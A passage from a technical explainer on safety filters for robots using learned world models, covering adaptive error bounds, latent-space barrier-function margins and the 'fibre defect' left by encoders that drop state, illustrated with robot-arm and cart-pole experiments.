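The researchers used a real robot arm to replay recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They made 480 runs, some under normal conditions, others with a sudden jerk or delayed images. With delayed images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. In a simulated task of moving a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions but often left the task unfinished. The new filter completed the task most often. The search for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 ms to 40 ms per step, within the 67 ms available.

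These results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee is weak. For the real arm, it limits the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the radius to

0.20 + 0.25 + 17/T,

where T is the number of steps. The first term is the adaptive target, the second comes from the cap, and the third allows for the time the method needs to adjust. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, the error may exceed the radius 56% of the time. Even this limit holds with a probability of only 75%, and only if the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones. A filter that intervenes can break that condition by producing recovery movements absent from the recordings.

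A long-run average is a poor match for an "always" requirement. If a bound fails at 10% of 1,000 steps, all 100 failures could happen in a row, just as the robot passes a pedestrian. A useless method could reach the same average by setting an infinite bound at nine steps out of ten and an impossibly small one at the tenth. Similarly, an average over all hazards hid how often one filter accepted pushes into the maze's block. A whole-episode guarantee rules out clusters of failures in all but a stated share of runs, though it needs exchangeable runs or a limit on how much conditions change.

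Adaptive methods also react late. The filter can detect that the floor is slippery only after the robot has started to slide. Lin and colleagues' monitor has to wait five steps to check a prediction about those steps. If the first large error causes the collision, a wider margin at the next step cannot prevent it.

### From the latent state to the world

So far, the filter has compared latent states with each other. To guarantee safety in the world, it needs two more margins, one for errors in predicting the latent state and one for what the encoder leaves out.

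Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive the first. Take a control barrier function V whose predicted value may fall to no less than 0.85 of its current value at each step. If the latent prediction is wrong by at most r, and L is the Lipschitz constant of V, then the next value satisfies

V(next) ≥ 0.85 · V(current) − L · r.

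If L · r = 0.03 and V starts at zero, V may fall to −0.03 after one step and to −0.0555 after two. It can approach −0.03/0.15 = −0.2 but never fall below it. The required margin is therefore L · r divided by 0.15, so halving the prediction error halves it.

This margin keeps the latent state in an acceptable region. To conclude that the robot itself is safe, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state in the world maps to it. An encoder that discards too much information may leave no safe latent states, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

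*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) replaces this all-or-nothing condition with the second margin, the fibre defect. In the earlier example, situations with clearances of 2.0 m and 1.2 m shared a latent state, so the defect was 0.8 m. If V is in metres and never exceeds the true safety value of the reference state, the true value is at least V − 0.8. Since prediction errors can lower V to −0.2, the true value could be as low as −1.0. The filter must therefore apply its rule to V − 1.0 instead of V. Someone also has to check that the robot can still obey the rule at this stricter boundary.

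Sometimes the defect is infinite. Mootz and colleagues give the example of a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m either side of the centre. An encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position. The pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so a world model can predict these latent states perfectly. Two simulated runs had identical latent states and actions throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 s and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 s. No monitor that reads only latent states and actions can distinguish these runs, and no margin on V is large enough.

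A missing quantity does less harm if it settles down by itself. It stays within a fixed range if differences in it shrink over time and outside influences on it are limited. The defect is then finite as long as the safety value does not change too steeply with the quantity. A growing quantity is harmless if safety does not depend on it. For linear systems, engineers can check these conditions before training a filter.

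Another experiment shows that the first margin is a poor guide to the second. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair had an extra training term that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The safety value was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end.

| | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Average latent prediction error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
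| Median estimated fibre defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable safe region after both margins | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing encoders by prediction error alone would have favored the worse ones. The table leaves out one encoder whose cart ran off the track. The other 59 kept the cart on the track, so the last row shows whether a guarantee is possible, not how safely the carts drove.

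Both margins are hard to measure on a real robot. The bound r must cover every state the robot could reach, so the largest recorded prediction error may underestimate it. The fibre defect concerns states that share a latent state, so estimating it requires the true states, for example from a motion-capture system in a laboratory. An engineer can then look for recordings with nearly identical latent states and compare their true clearances.

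In simulation, Mootz and colleagues searched for pairs of different states that had almost the same latent state. For the encoders without the extra term, they found pairs in which one cart was near the centre and the other about 1.5 m away. Such a search can miss the worst pair, and it can also exaggerate the defect by comparing latent states that are close but not identical. Their encoders received the true state as input and had only two latent dimensions, so nobody has yet shown that this way of estimating the defect works for a world model trained on images.
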